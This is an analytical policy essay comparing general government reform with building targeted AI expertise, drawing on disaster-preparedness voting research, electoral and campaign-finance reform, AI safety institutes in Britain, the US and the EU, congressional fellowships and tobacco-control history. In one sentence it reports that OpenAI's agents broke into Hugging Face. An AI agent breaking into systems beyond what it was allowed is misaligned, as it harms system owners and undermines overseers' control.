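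Voters' indifference is costly because preparedness saves more money than it costs. A 1% rise in preparedness spending over two election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by about 0.105%. Damage averaged $47 billion a cycle, so this saved about $49 million. Spending averaged $670 million over two cycles, so the extra 1% cost $6.7 million. That is about $7.40 saved for each dollar spent, in a single four-year cycle. Healy and Malhotra assumed that money could earn 4% a year elsewhere and that a project loses 6% of its value each year. On those assumptions, the first cycle's savings are worth about two-thirds of $7.40 today, and each later cycle's are worth about two-thirds of the one before, for a total of about $15 per dollar.

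That figure is imprecise. The standard error of the 0.105% estimate implies that the return over one cycle could plausibly be anywhere from about $1.60 to $13, though even the lower end would make preparedness a good investment. The figure is also an average, so the next project may do less good than those the government has already chosen. The US Chamber of Commerce arrived at a similar figure, $13 saved per dollar, according to Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026).

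Results from France agree with the American ones. Morvan and Paty (2023), in *Natural disasters and voter gratitude*, found that disasters did much less damage to the budgets of towns with prevention plans, but that voters did not reward mayors for the plans.

### Voters may want prevention after all

Healy and Malhotra concluded from election results that voters are short-sighted, without asking voters what they wanted. For *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024), Gilens, Mendelberg and Short surveyed 2,932 American adults in 2021 and another 2,104 in 2023. In the first survey, 69% wanted the government to put prevention ahead of relief and 20% preferred the reverse. Majorities of Trump voters and of people who distrusted government also favoured prevention. Most kept that view after reading arguments for relief.

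The survey also described a governor seeking re-election and varied what the governor had done. Respondents learned that any extra spending had meant higher taxes and cuts to other programmes. Raising prevention spending increased support for the governor 3.3 times as much as raising relief spending did. The share who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points with more prevention spending and 1.5 points with more relief spending.

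People may give researchers sensible answers and then vote differently, so Gilens and colleagues looked at state ballot measures on disaster prevention since 1990. Voters approved 9 of the 11 (82%) that legislatures had put on general election ballots, compared with about 75% of all measures that legislatures put on those ballots. Legislatures may have chosen favourable times for the disaster prevention measures, such as the months after a flood, although they can choose a favourable time for any measure.

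The two studies are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. The people in the survey knew what the governor had done, whereas few real voters know whether their county received a flood-control grant. Research by the political scientists Bechtel and Mannino, summarised in WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), similarly attributes opposition to preparedness to missing or mistaken information about its benefits, rather than to a lack of personal experience of disasters. According to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor found that legislators overestimate how much the public cares about relief. That belief gives legislators little reason to publicise preventive work such as levees.

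Telling voters about more prevention projects may not help much if they cannot tell a useful project from a favour to a contractor. In the model in *Preventing Prevention* (Gailmard and Patty, 2019), voters are fully rational but cannot see a politician's motives, and they re-elect incumbents even though they know those incumbents spend too little on prevention. Gilens and colleagues found little sign that voters suspect such favours. Respondents to their survey rated the risk of corruption a fairly weak reason to prefer relief to prevention.

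These explanations imply different remedies for a funder to support. If voters disliked prevention, only an institution that shielded politicians from them would help. If they like it but do not notice it, the remedy is publicity, which a safety group can start on at once. Healy and Malhotra give a suggestive example. In the late 1990s, a federal programme called Project Impact gave selected communities $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters with local businesses. Between 1996 and 2000, the Democratic vote share rose about 1.9 points more in those communities than elsewhere, though they may have differed in other ways.

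Attention also fades quickly after a disaster. In late 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents named the repair of levees and pumps as one of their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters called flood protection their top concern. The two polls asked slightly different questions, but the drop is too large for that to explain all of it. *Disaster Relief Over Climate Action*, on the Journal of Politics blog, reports that the Green Party's national surge after the German floods of 2021 vanished within weeks, while incumbents who promised money for reconstruction gained. Campaigners who wait for an AI accident should expect brief public interest in preventing the next one, and strong pressure on politicians to compensate the victims instead.

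AI rules should also have an advantage over levees, because taxpayers pay for a levee while companies pay most of the cost of a testing requirement. Politicians who support such a requirement therefore risk angering a well-organised industry more than they risk angering voters.

### Changing the voting system

Most American elections use plurality voting, in which the candidate with the most votes wins even without a majority. In many districts one party is almost certain to win, so the small, committed group who vote in its primary effectively choose the winner. Reformers argue that politicians who had to please a wider public would cooperate more and plan further ahead. If so, a bipartisan AI bill would have a better chance of passing.

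Ranked-choice voting lets voters rank candidates. If nobody has a majority, officials eliminate the last-placed candidate and pass those ballots to each voter's next choice, repeating this until somebody wins. Alaska adopted the system in 2020, along with a single open primary from which four candidates of any party advance. The primary probably helped Senator Lisa Murkowski win re-election in 2022. The state Republican Party had censured her for voting to convict Donald Trump in his second impeachment trial, and she did not have to face a Republican-only primary.

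Ranked-choice voting does not always favour the candidate with the widest appeal, as Alaska's special election for the US House in August 2022 showed. The Democrat Mary Peltola won 40% of first choices, and two Republicans, Sarah Palin and Nick Begich, won 31% and 28%. Officials eliminated Begich, and Peltola beat Palin in the final count. The published ballots show that Begich would have beaten either opponent in a two-person race.

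Approval voting avoids the eliminations by letting people vote for as many candidates as they like. Fargo, North Dakota, adopted it in 2018 and St. Louis in 2020. North Dakota's legislature banned the method in 2025, ending its use in Fargo without asking the city's voters. Reformers who work city by city run the risk that a state legislature will overrule them.

Evidence on whether these systems change how legislators behave is thin. In a 2014 study, the political scientists Eric McGhee, Seth Masket and three colleagues compared state legislators who had come through different kinds of primary, and found that opening primaries to more voters made little difference to how extreme the winners were. Later work on California, where the top two primary candidates, whatever their party, have advanced to the general election since 2012, has found some moderation, but not much.

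The states that have acted on frontier AI also don't give much reason to think that voting rules matter greatly. California passed SB 53 with an open primary, and New York passed the RAISE Act with primaries open only to party members. Both are large, Democratic states with big technology industries, which is a more likely explanation for the laws than their primary rules.

Voters have also been reluctant to change. In November 2024 they rejected ranked-choice voting, open primaries or both in Colorado, Idaho, Nevada and Oregon, although supporters across the country had raised more than $100 million. Nevadans had approved the same measure two years earlier, but their constitution required them to approve it twice. Missouri banned ranked-choice voting, and more than a dozen states had done so by the end of 2025. Washington, D.C. approved it. Alaskans kept their system by 743 votes out of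 about 321,000, and opponents then gathered signatures to put repeal on the ballot again in 2026. A donor who funded Alaska's reform in 2020 would have needed to help defend it twice within six years.

Proportional representation, which gives parties seats roughly in line with their share of the vote, is a larger change. A party that cared mainly about AI safety could win seats with a few per cent of the national vote, and might then bargain for a safety law in return for joining a coalition. A small party hostile to regulation could use the same leverage to block one. New Zealand switched after a referendum in 1993, but such victories are rare. In 2005 nearly 58% of voters in British Columbia backed a proportional system, but the province required 60%. In the United States a 1967 law requires states to elect House members from single-member districts, so adopting proportional representation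 for the House would require Congress to change the rules under which its members were elected.

The best evidence on electoral systems and long-term problems comes from comparing carbon policy across countries. No study links ranked-choice voting, approval voting, open primaries or proportional representation to better handling of catastrophic risk. Founders Pledge's *Medium Investigation*, which its staff wrote in about 15 days around 2021, notes that voting reforms usually depend on referendums, most of which fail. It adds that many voters are poorly informed, so a system that represents them more faithfully may not produce better policy. Voters who do not know which politicians invested in prevention cannot reward them, even with a ranked ballot.

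### Limits on campaign money

US courts leave little room for limits on political money, though such limits may seem a direct way to protect AI legislation after AI-focused super PACs spent more than $70 million on the 2026 elections. The Supreme Court has treated spending on political speech as constitutionally protected since 1976, and in 2010 it extended that protection to independent spending by corporations. In 2024 about three-quarters of voters in Maine supported a $5,000 limit on donations to super PACs, but a federal judge blocked it the following year.

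Money may also matter less to election results than people suppose. Founders Pledge was 60% confident that campaign finance has no large effect on who wins, and 90% confident that reforming it is not the best intervention available. It relied mostly on research about general elections, and money might do more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates. The threat of spending might also frighten politicians who are never attacked, which would not appear in win rates.

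ALEC makes no campaign contributions, yet it helped pass hundreds of laws by giving legislators drafts and research. If AI companies can do the same, a strict cap on donations would leave much of their influence in place. Someone worried about industry influence on AI laws may achieve more by funding independent technical advice than by campaigning for a cap that a court is likely to strike down.

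### Speaking for future generations

People who are not yet born cannot vote. John and MacAskill's paper on reforming government for their benefit proposes four institutions, listed in the introduction to *The Long View* (Cargill and John 2021). Governments would set up research bodies to study the long term, and would have to publish assessments of how proposed laws would affect future generations. Randomly chosen citizens would meet in "futures assemblies" to advise on behalf of those generations. The most ambitious proposal is an extra chamber of the legislature to represent them, which would have to approve every bill before it became law.

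Nobody has created such a chamber, but several countries have tried milder versions. Founders Pledge reproduces a table, from research by Jones and colleagues in 2018, of the official bodies that then existed or had existed:

| Country | Dates | Main powers |
|---|---|---|
| Finland | 1993– | Research and advice, as a committee of parliament |
| Israel | 2001–2006 | Could initiate or veto legislation |
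| Scotland | 2005– | Research, advice and education |
| Hungary | 2008–2012 | Investigated complaints and enforced the law |
| Singapore | 2009– | Research and advice, inside the prime minister's office |
| Wales | 2016– | Recommendations that public bodies must follow |

The two bodies that closed, in Israel and Hungary, were the ones that could obstruct a government directly. Advisory bodies last longer because they are easier to ignore. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but a government has an obvious motive to abolish an office that blocks its plans, and OTA's closure after it had offended supporters of missile defence fits the pattern.

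Wales is the main test of a middle course. A 2015 law requires public bodies there to consider the long-term effects of their decisions and created a commissioner to monitor them. The commissioner's recommendations are not strictly binding, since a public body can depart from one if it has good reason. In the best-known case, the commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a motorway relief road near Newport, which the Welsh government cancelled in 2019. The first minister gave cost as the main reason and said he would also have rejected the road for its effect on the environment, so the commissioner may have influenced him or merely agreed with him. Nothing comparable has happened with a catastrophic risk, and no study links any of the six bodies to better handling of one.

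The theory behind such bodies also fits AI less well than it fits climate change. Founders Pledge observes that the interests of present and future people conflict most when a danger is distant, because present people make the sacrifices to prevent it and others benefit. When the danger is close, present people want to prevent it for their own sake, even without a representative for future people. In about 2021, Founders Pledge cited AI as a risk that many expected to stay very low for about a decade. By 2026, the people who campaign hardest on AI mostly fear a disaster within their own lifetimes, which removes much of the conflict.

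Founders Pledge argues that a generation that cares about its own survival may still accept more risk than it would if it gave full weight to everyone who might come later. It compares a skydiver who jumps alone with one who jumps with all their children and grandchildren strapped on. Both want to live, but the second should jump less often. The argument is sound, but it shows only that there is some underinvestment in reducing risk. Founders Pledge thought that work aimed directly at particular risks was probably more effective than general institutional reform.

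A cheaper approach is to organise sympathetic legislators. Britain's All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations, an informal club of members from different parties, had the equivalent of one full-time employee for a year. Cargill and John credit it with recruiting 75 parliamentarians, launching an inquiry into long-term policymaking and pushing Parliament to set up a committee on how the government assesses and manages risk. It also supported Lord Bird's bill to extend the Welsh model to the whole country, which passed the House of Lords but not the Commons. Cargill and John ran an organisation that advises donors on long-term causes, so they had reason to present the group as a success. Even so, one salary is little to spend on a parliamentary inquiry, and a similar group devoted to AI would cost no more and would spend all its time on that risk.

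## Building AI expertise inside government

Building targeted capacity, the middle course, can be quicker than general reform because a government has to staff only the few public bodies that deal with frontier AI. The staff also stay useful when opinions about the right rules change. Engineers who can test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen could support a licensing system, a transparency law, or a government that wanted only to be warned of dangers, without making rules.

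American experience partly supports the claim about changing rules. Under President Biden, the Commerce Department set up an AI Safety Institute and proposed requiring developers of the most advanced models to report their safety tests and security measures to the department. Officials abandoned the proposed rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The institute survived and was renamed twice. But in 2026 it lost two directors and stopped publishing its research, so a body can outlast a change of government and still do much less than its founders intended.

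### Three public bodies

The American body, until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Like Britain's AI Security Institute, it tests advanced models with the companies' consent. The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, also enforces the AI Act.

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office |
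|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £60 million a year planned to 2029/30, plus £120 million announced in October 2026 | $10 million a year | About €46 million to set it up |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff by 2025 | Very few, and no permanent head | More than 125, only some of whom work on advanced models |
| Hiring | Recruits from AI companies and pays extra for technical skills | Slow federal procedures | Slow EU procedures, with pressure to balance nationalities |
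| Legal footing | Part of a ministry, with no power to demand access to models | Part of a ministry, with no statute of its own | Can demand documents, test models and seek fines under the AI Act |
| Output | Tests before release, free testing software, published research | Tests whose results it no longer publishes | A code of practice for developers of general-purpose models |

The basic British figures come from the science and technology ministry (DSIT, 2025), which planned only enough money to maintain the institute's existing operations. HM Treasury added the £120 million for testing, research and technical standards in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the government spent that evenly over, for example, three years, the institute's total budget would be about £100 million a year.

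CAISSI's annual budget of $10 million is about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). The American economy is roughly eight times the size of Britain's, so Britain spends about sixty times as much relative to national output. Leading the Future and Public First spent twice CAISSI's budget on a single House primary in New York.

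The centre has little funding and unstable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months (Stanciuc, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, July 2026). The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the centre's parent body, has also been acting director since then. In August members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. That month *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors* (Tucker, 2026) described a new federal process for advanced models, with many details kept confidential.

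The EU office has the strongest powers. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Most leading developers signed the code of practice, though Meta refused. Signatories write a detailed safety framework and a report on how each model complies with it, and send some of these documents to the office. The American and British bodies can only ask for such information. But most of the companies are American, so the EU's power over them depends on their wanting to sell in Europe.

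### Why the American centre has fallen behind

Neither legislation nor higher pay for each engineer explains the gap with Britain. The British institute, which describes itself as a research organisation within DSIT, has no statute of its own either. Britain has advertised senior technical posts at up to about £145,000, close to the top of the ordinary US federal pay scale.

Britain created many more posts, and its prime ministers protected them. The institute began in 2023 as a taskforce with £100 million and Rishi Sunak's personal backing. Hiring researchers from leading AI companies was a performance target under both Sunak and his Labour successor, Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has increased its budget. In the United States, the equivalent institute was given a new name and purpose after a change of president.

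The centre may now be moving closer to the president. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reports that in October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the move on coordination problems with the Commerce Department. A month later, two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political staff could alter or suppress findings to please the industry. Others expect the move to bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

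The British case gives the optimists some support, because its AI Security Institute is also close to power. The institute's vice-chair, Jade Leung, is security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). At the end of November the institute's directors wrote to Prime Minister Burnham about the growing risks (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said that "current safety techniques have significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence the techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham asked them to publish the letter and quoted their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the same day.

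He also set up a cabinet committee on AI, promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, and asked the institute to publish details of new international standards. Fischer-Nielsen (2026) points out in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden* that his government had until then been more lenient on AI than the rest of Europe. The letter was not the only influence on him. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him saying it was "unbelievable" how quickly the issue had grown since July, and an apparently AI-assisted cyberattack had forced services at the work and pensions ministry offline the week before.

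The episode is still good evidence that targeted capacity can help with the first two steps of policymaking, noticing a risk and getting leaders to act on it. It is weaker evidence of the institute's independence, because the letter supported what Burnham wanted to say. A finding that embarrassed him would be a harder test, and Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. The institute also lacks power. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists requests that companies be transparent and an offer to evaluate their models, but no legal duty to accept.

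Both bodies therefore depend on the goodwill of the companies they test. Company support, such as OpenAI's call for a stronger American centre, makes targeted capacity easier to secure than a binding rule. But companies may also see voluntary testing as a less demanding substitute for binding rules.

### Effective agencies in weak states

The choice between building AI expertise and pursuing general reform depends partly on whether an expert agency can work well when the government around it does not. If it cannot, a funder should start by supporting reform of the wider government.

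For *Patchwork Leviathan* (2020), the sociologist Erin McDonnell did fieldwork in Ghana, where much of the civil service performed poorly but a few units, including parts of the central bank and a policy division in the finance ministry, worked to a high standard under the same laws and presidents. She compared these units with successful agencies in other places and periods, such as Brazil's national development bank, Nigeria's food and drug regulator, and the Salt Inspectorate, which collected China's salt tax through the civil wars of the early twentieth century.

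Her explanation is that these units brought together officials who care about doing the work properly. Every weak state has some, but they are scarce, and one working alone in an ordinary office soon adapts to colleagues who don't care. A small unit that controls its own hiring can gather enough of them to hold one another to a standard, and newcomers then adapt to the group. Suppose 2% of a civil service of 10,000 people have this attitude. If they are spread evenly, an office of 20 has fewer than one on average, though there are enough of them to fill ten such offices.

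The units also needed outsiders to protect them. Foreign lenders backed the Salt Inspectorate because the Chinese government had pledged the salt tax as security for a loan. Nigeria's drug regulator had the president's support when its head, Dora Akunyili, took on the trade in fake medicines. She needed that support because the work was dangerous, and gunmen shot at her car in 2003.

McDonnell's main cases are successes, so they show that effective agencies are possible in weak states, but not how often attempts to build them work. Several also produced something governments badly want, such as tax revenue or a stable currency. A body that tests AI models instead produces warnings, which leaders may find inconvenient, and nobody notices quickly if the warnings stop. Nigeria's regulator is the closest parallel, because it protected the public from dangerous products against the wishes of people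 who profited from them.

With those limits, the research suggests that targeted capacity is a better way to produce AI expertise than general reform. Britain's institute had control over hiring and a protector, and CAISSI had neither for long. The wider cuts to the federal workforce cannot have helped the centre, but a president who wanted a strong testing body could probably build one without first repairing the civil service. An American funder could campaign for a larger budget, special hiring powers and a legal duty to publish. In June, the House science committee's bill included a modest budget of $20 million a year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right figure.

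General reform matters more once the experts have found a problem. A warning that a model can help attackers break into government systems is useful only if ordinary departments can repair those systems. Britain probably has the best-funded AI testing body of any government, but attackers still took a large ministry's services offline in November. Burnham responded by ordering a review of every department's cyber defences, which the testing body could not have carried out.

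Courts can also weaken expert agencies. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two Supreme Court decisions will significantly erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss members of independent commissions. CAISI is part of a cabinet department and never had such independence, so the rulings matter more for any AI regulator that Congress might create. The federation proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors and assign them to developers. Developers would pay into a common fund, so no auditor would depend on the company it was judging for work.

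### Preparing to regulate

Christoph Winter and Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the group that analysed the ban on state AI laws in a single night, make the fullest case for putting capacity first. Their essay *Radical Optionality*, published in April 2026, rests on four assumptions:

1. There is a real possibility that AI will change the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, and within ten years.
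2. Nobody knows what such systems will be able to do, what dangers and benefits they will bring, or how society should handle them.
3. A technology this powerful will have military as well as civilian uses, so governments will have to oversee it to some degree.
4. Building institutions that can do this takes years, so governments cannot wait until the systems exist.

Someone who accepts all four has reason to make preparations that would help in many futures. Winter and Bullock first propose that developers publish what they can without revealing trade secrets and report more sensitive details to a federal office. They think the burden would be small. Under the abandoned Commerce Department rule, about five companies would each have sent one email every few months. Auditors would later check whether a company's safety plan was adequate and whether the company followed it.

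They also want to protect employees who tell the government about serious dangers, even where the company has broken no law. California's SB 53 covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks. Other proposals include security standards to stop foreign governments stealing models, a competition-law exemption so that companies can share safety information, and a permanent legal basis and more money for the testing centre. They also suggest a reserve corps of private-sector experts whom the government could call in at short notice in an emergency.

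They argue that governments should spend almost without limit on such measures because even a 5% chance of making the transition go better would justify the cost. This reasoning does not help a donor decide where to give a fixed sum, since it applies equally to a campaign or a civil service reform with a 5% chance of success.

Their fourth assumption, which matters most for the timing of a donor's choice, fits ordinary government procedure better than it fits Britain's institute. Sunak's government announced the taskforce in April 2023, and the institute that succeeded it published its first test results 13 months later. The EU office opened in 2024 and was still struggling to hire two years later, partly because of pressure to give each member state its share of posts. A government that acts urgently can evidently build a useful testing body in little more than a year, but it can't count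 on having that urgency at the right time.

### The case for binding rules now

People who want strict rules immediately, such as requiring a company to get a licence before it builds a more powerful system, think preparation wastes time. Winter and Bullock answer that governments predict technology badly and rarely go back to correct their laws. Congress regulated home taping in 1992, just before personal computers made the law largely obsolete. The $100 million training-cost threshold in California's SB 1047 would have gone out of date just as fast. A few months after the bill was vetoed, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on an earlier one, whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

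The California example supports careful drafting more than delay, since legislators could have let an agency update the threshold, as Winter and Bullock themselves recommend. Passing a law takes years, as building capacity does, which is a reason to start early on legislation too. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress passed only 27 laws in 2023. Without legal authority, even excellent testers could only publish a warning, which CAISI's testers currently can't do.

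The disagreement is narrower than it looks, since *Radical Optionality* also proposes binding rules, in the form of reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protections. Winter and Bullock want to postpone only restrictions on building or releasing models. They accept that preparation will stop being enough if severe dangers become imminent, but leave open who decides when that has happened. Since they wrote, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face, and the British institute has warned that AI capabilities could outpace the ability to control them. Supporters of binding rules can reasonably argue that preparation is no longer enough.

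A compromise is to pass restrictions that take effect only under stated conditions. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the International AI Safety Report: governments that act early may lock in weak or badly aimed measures, while those that wait for proof may leave people exposed to harm. Xavier suggests setting triggers in advance, so that stricter controls apply automatically if a model shows a certain capability. The paper synthesizes earlier research and does not test whether the proposal works. Triggers would settle beforehand who decides, but a competent body would still have to notice that a developer had crossed the line, and the developer would have a strong incentive to dispute the finding. Campaigners who win such a law would still need the testing staff.

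Winter and Bullock have the stronger position politically, because nearly everyone, including the companies, says they want better testing. They urge people who prefer stricter rules to support capacity anyway while still campaigning for them. That is sensible advice for campaigners who can do both, but a funder has to divide a budget. Broad agreement that testing matters also did not raise the American centre's budget above $10 million.

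### Two failures to prepare for

In *The AI Adoption Gap*, Vaintrob also considers what outsiders should do if the US government keeps falling behind companies in its use of AI. She describes two scenarios and thinks both are likely enough to deserve more attention in advance than they get.

In the first, the federal government becomes largely ineffective, so campaigns for federal rules would achieve little even if they won. She suggests building substitutes: independent auditors, more capable state governments, AI institutions in countries such as Britain or the Netherlands, and safety procedures agreed directly with companies. Technical safety research would also become more valuable, since it does not need a regulator.

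Parts of this scenario had happened by late 2026. CAISI had no permanent head, states were enforcing the only American laws on frontier developers, and Burnham was offering other countries the use of Britain's institute. But a foreign institute is a limited substitute, because it can test an American model only if the company allows it, and it has no say over what the company does inside its laboratories.

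In the second scenario, the government adopts AI slowly for years and then very fast, perhaps after a crisis or a change of priorities at the top. Agencies would cut corners on testing and security at a time when systems were more powerful and fewer companies supplied them. Important public functions could then depend on systems with hidden flaws.

To prepare for a rush by agencies to buy AI systems, Vaintrob proposes teams of experts whom agencies could borrow immediately, ready-made protocols for installing the systems safely, and continuous testing of the main products so that hurried buyers have results to consult. Outsiders can prepare much of this without the government's permission. The preparation would be wasted if the rush never came, but a team that could test systems for agencies could also test them for a regulator if Congress passed a law instead.

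### Experts on loan to Congress

Fellowships similarly build expertise in legislatures by lending specialists to offices that cannot afford to hire them. TechCongress has placed engineers and other technologists with members and committees since 2016, usually for about a year. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which began in 2022, places specialists in AI and biotechnology in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. A programme can place a fellow within months, without a new law or a change to congressional budgets.

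The best outcomes come from fellows who stay in government. TechCongress placed the privacy researcher Christopher Soghoian with Senator Ron Wyden in 2017, and Wyden later hired him. Nobody has compared offices that had fellows with similar offices that did not, so the fellows' effect on legislation is unknown.

Critics object to who funds AI fellows in Congress. Politico reported in October 2023 that Horizon's money came mainly from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that had links to OpenAI and Anthropic and got most of its own money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Horizon fellows were working for the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee, both of which write AI legislation. Some researchers thought the foundation was steering Congress towards hypothetical catastrophes and away from present harms such as biased software. They also feared that licensing rules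 would protect the leading companies from competitors. Two months later Politico reported that Google and Microsoft helped fund another group of AI fellows in Congress, so the concern about funders' influence applies to industry money too.

Fellows answer to the office that hosts them, and the office chooses whom to take, so a fellowship gives outside groups less influence than ALEC's model bills, in which the outside group supplies the text. But both work because legislators are short of staff, and a funder who decides which candidates enter the pool can shape the advice without giving instructions. Congress could remove most of this problem by paying for the posts. Until then, programmes can publish their donors, take money from several donors with different views, and select candidates for skill without asking what they think about AI risk.

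A safety-minded donor has a selfish reason to insist on such precautions, because members may discount even correct advice if opponents can present every expert on AI catastrophe as a billionaire's appointee.

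## Testing the choice against tobacco policy

Campaigners against smoking faced a rich industry with many allies in Congress, but they did not try to reform Congress first. They won rules from cities, states and courts, and federal regulation came last. Almost every country has had to deal with tobacco, so researchers can compare how well-run and badly run governments handled it.

### Forty-five years to a federal law

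In January 1964 the US Surgeon General published a report that, according to *Surveillance for Cancers Associated with Tobacco Use*, was the first to classify smoking as a cause of lung cancer. A committee of outside scientists wrote it. The Surgeon General had let the cigarette companies object to any proposed member, so they could not easily call the conclusion biased. The campaign against smoking thus began with something close to targeted capacity, a small group of experts that a health agency had brought together.

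Congress responded in 1965 with a law that put a mild warning on cigarette packs and stopped states and cities from requiring a stronger one, much as recent federal proposals would have overridden state AI laws. Campaigners did better where the tobacco companies had fewer lobbyists. In California they lost statewide votes on indoor smoking in 1978 and 1980, then turned to city councils. San Francisco restricted smoking in workplaces in 1983, and its voters upheld the rule against an industry-financed challenge. Hundreds of cities passed rules of their own. The companies then persuaded many state legislatures to bar cities from going further than state law.

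States also sued. Mississippi was the first, in 1994, demanding that the companies repay what it had spent treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the companies agreed with a group of state attorneys general to pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept regulation by the FDA, in return for protection from class actions. The bargain needed an act of Congress. Many health campaigners thought it let the companies off too lightly, and senators raised the price. The companies then withdrew and advertised heavily against the bill. In June 1998, 57 senators voted to end debate on it, three fewer than they needed.

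Five months later, 46 states settled with the tobacco companies without Congress. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over 25 years and to stop using billboards and cartoon characters in their advertising, but the settlement gave the FDA no new powers.

The FDA had already tried to regulate cigarettes without a new law. In 1996, after its investigators collected evidence that companies controlled the nicotine in cigarettes, it declared that it could regulate cigarettes as drug-delivery devices. The Supreme Court ruled five to four in 2000 that Congress had never given the agency that authority. Although the FDA had capable staff and a finished rule, it had to wait 13 years, until June 2009, for Congress to pass a law granting the authority, with the support of Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company.

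Opponents of the 1997 bargain can point out that the states got a large settlement anyway and that smokers kept the right to sue together. But federal regulation came 11 years later than it would have if the bill had passed. The safety groups that opposed the Great American AI Act in 2026 took a similar risk.

### What the campaigns achieved

Smoking among American adults fell from 43% in 1965 to 18% about 50 years later (Hall and Doran, 2016, *How Much Can the USA Reduce Health Care Costs by Reducing Smoking?*). Theodore Holford and colleagues estimated in 2014 that tobacco control prevented 8 million early deaths in the United States between 1964 and 2012. They used health surveys to reconstruct the smoking habits of people born in each year, then simulated what would have happened if pre-1964 habits had continued. This method credits tobacco control with everyone who quit because of the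 Surgeon General's 1964 report, including people who only read about it in a newspaper.

Holford's team attributed about 30% of the rise in life expectancy at age 40 to tobacco control. In *Estimating Benefits of Past, Current, and Future Reductions in Smoking Rates*, van Meijgaard and Fielding (2012) attribute a smaller share of the gain in life expectancy since 1960 to it, 9% for men and 14% for women. Their model allows for the other diseases that may kill a person who avoids a smoking death. The benefit is large on either estimate, but neither separates the effects of information, campaigning and competent administration.

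Californian voters approved Proposition 99 in 1988, which raised the cigarette tax by 25 cents a pack and paid for anti-smoking education. Sales were already falling across the country, so a simple comparison of California before and after the vote would overstate the measure's effect. *Synthetic Control Methods for Comparative Case Studies* (Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller, 2010) therefore compares California with a weighted average of other states, with the weights chosen to match California as closely as possible before the vote. By 2000, annual sales in California were about 26 packs a person lower than in that weighted average.

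Mendez (2026) repeated the analysis in *The Synthetic Control Method in Stata* and found an average reduction of 19 packs per person per year. He also tested whether chance could explain the result by treating each of the other 38 states as though it had passed the measure. A gap as striking as California's would turn up by chance about once in 39 tries. The data record sales, not smoking, so some of the reduction may reflect Californians buying cigarettes in Nevada, but the measure almost certainly worked.

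The campaign succeeded by bypassing a legislature that had refused to raise the tax. But Governor Pete Wilson halted the anti-smoking advertisements in 1992, and legislators later diverted education money to medical care. Health groups sued over both decisions and won. Funders of an AI campaign should likewise expect to keep paying to defend the law after it passes.

General reformers can claim some of the credit, because Californians could pass the tax themselves only through the ballot initiative. The state had introduced the initiative in 1911, largely to break a railway company's hold on its politics. Supporters of general reform hope that reforms will help campaigns on subjects the reformers had not considered, and this one did, but 77 years later.

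The evidence that campaigners were necessary is weaker than the evidence that the laws worked. *Tobacco Control and Health Advocacy in the European Union* (2015) describes the research on campaign alliances as largely conceptual and anecdotal. Studies like Abadie's measure a law's effects, but the evidence that it needed a campaign to pass is historical. The history of the minimum smoking age is fairly persuasive. The town of Needham, Massachusetts, raised it to 21 in 2005, other towns and then states copied the rule, and Congress adopted it in 2019. *US Tobacco 21 Policies and Potential Mortality Reductions by State* (Tam, Crippen and colleagues, 2024) estimates that these laws, if fully enforced, could prevent up to 526,000 early deaths by 2100.

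### The tobacco treaty

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in 2003. By 2019 it had 181 members, but the United States had signed and not ratified it. Members promise to tax tobacco, restrict smoking in public places, require warnings on packs and limit advertising.

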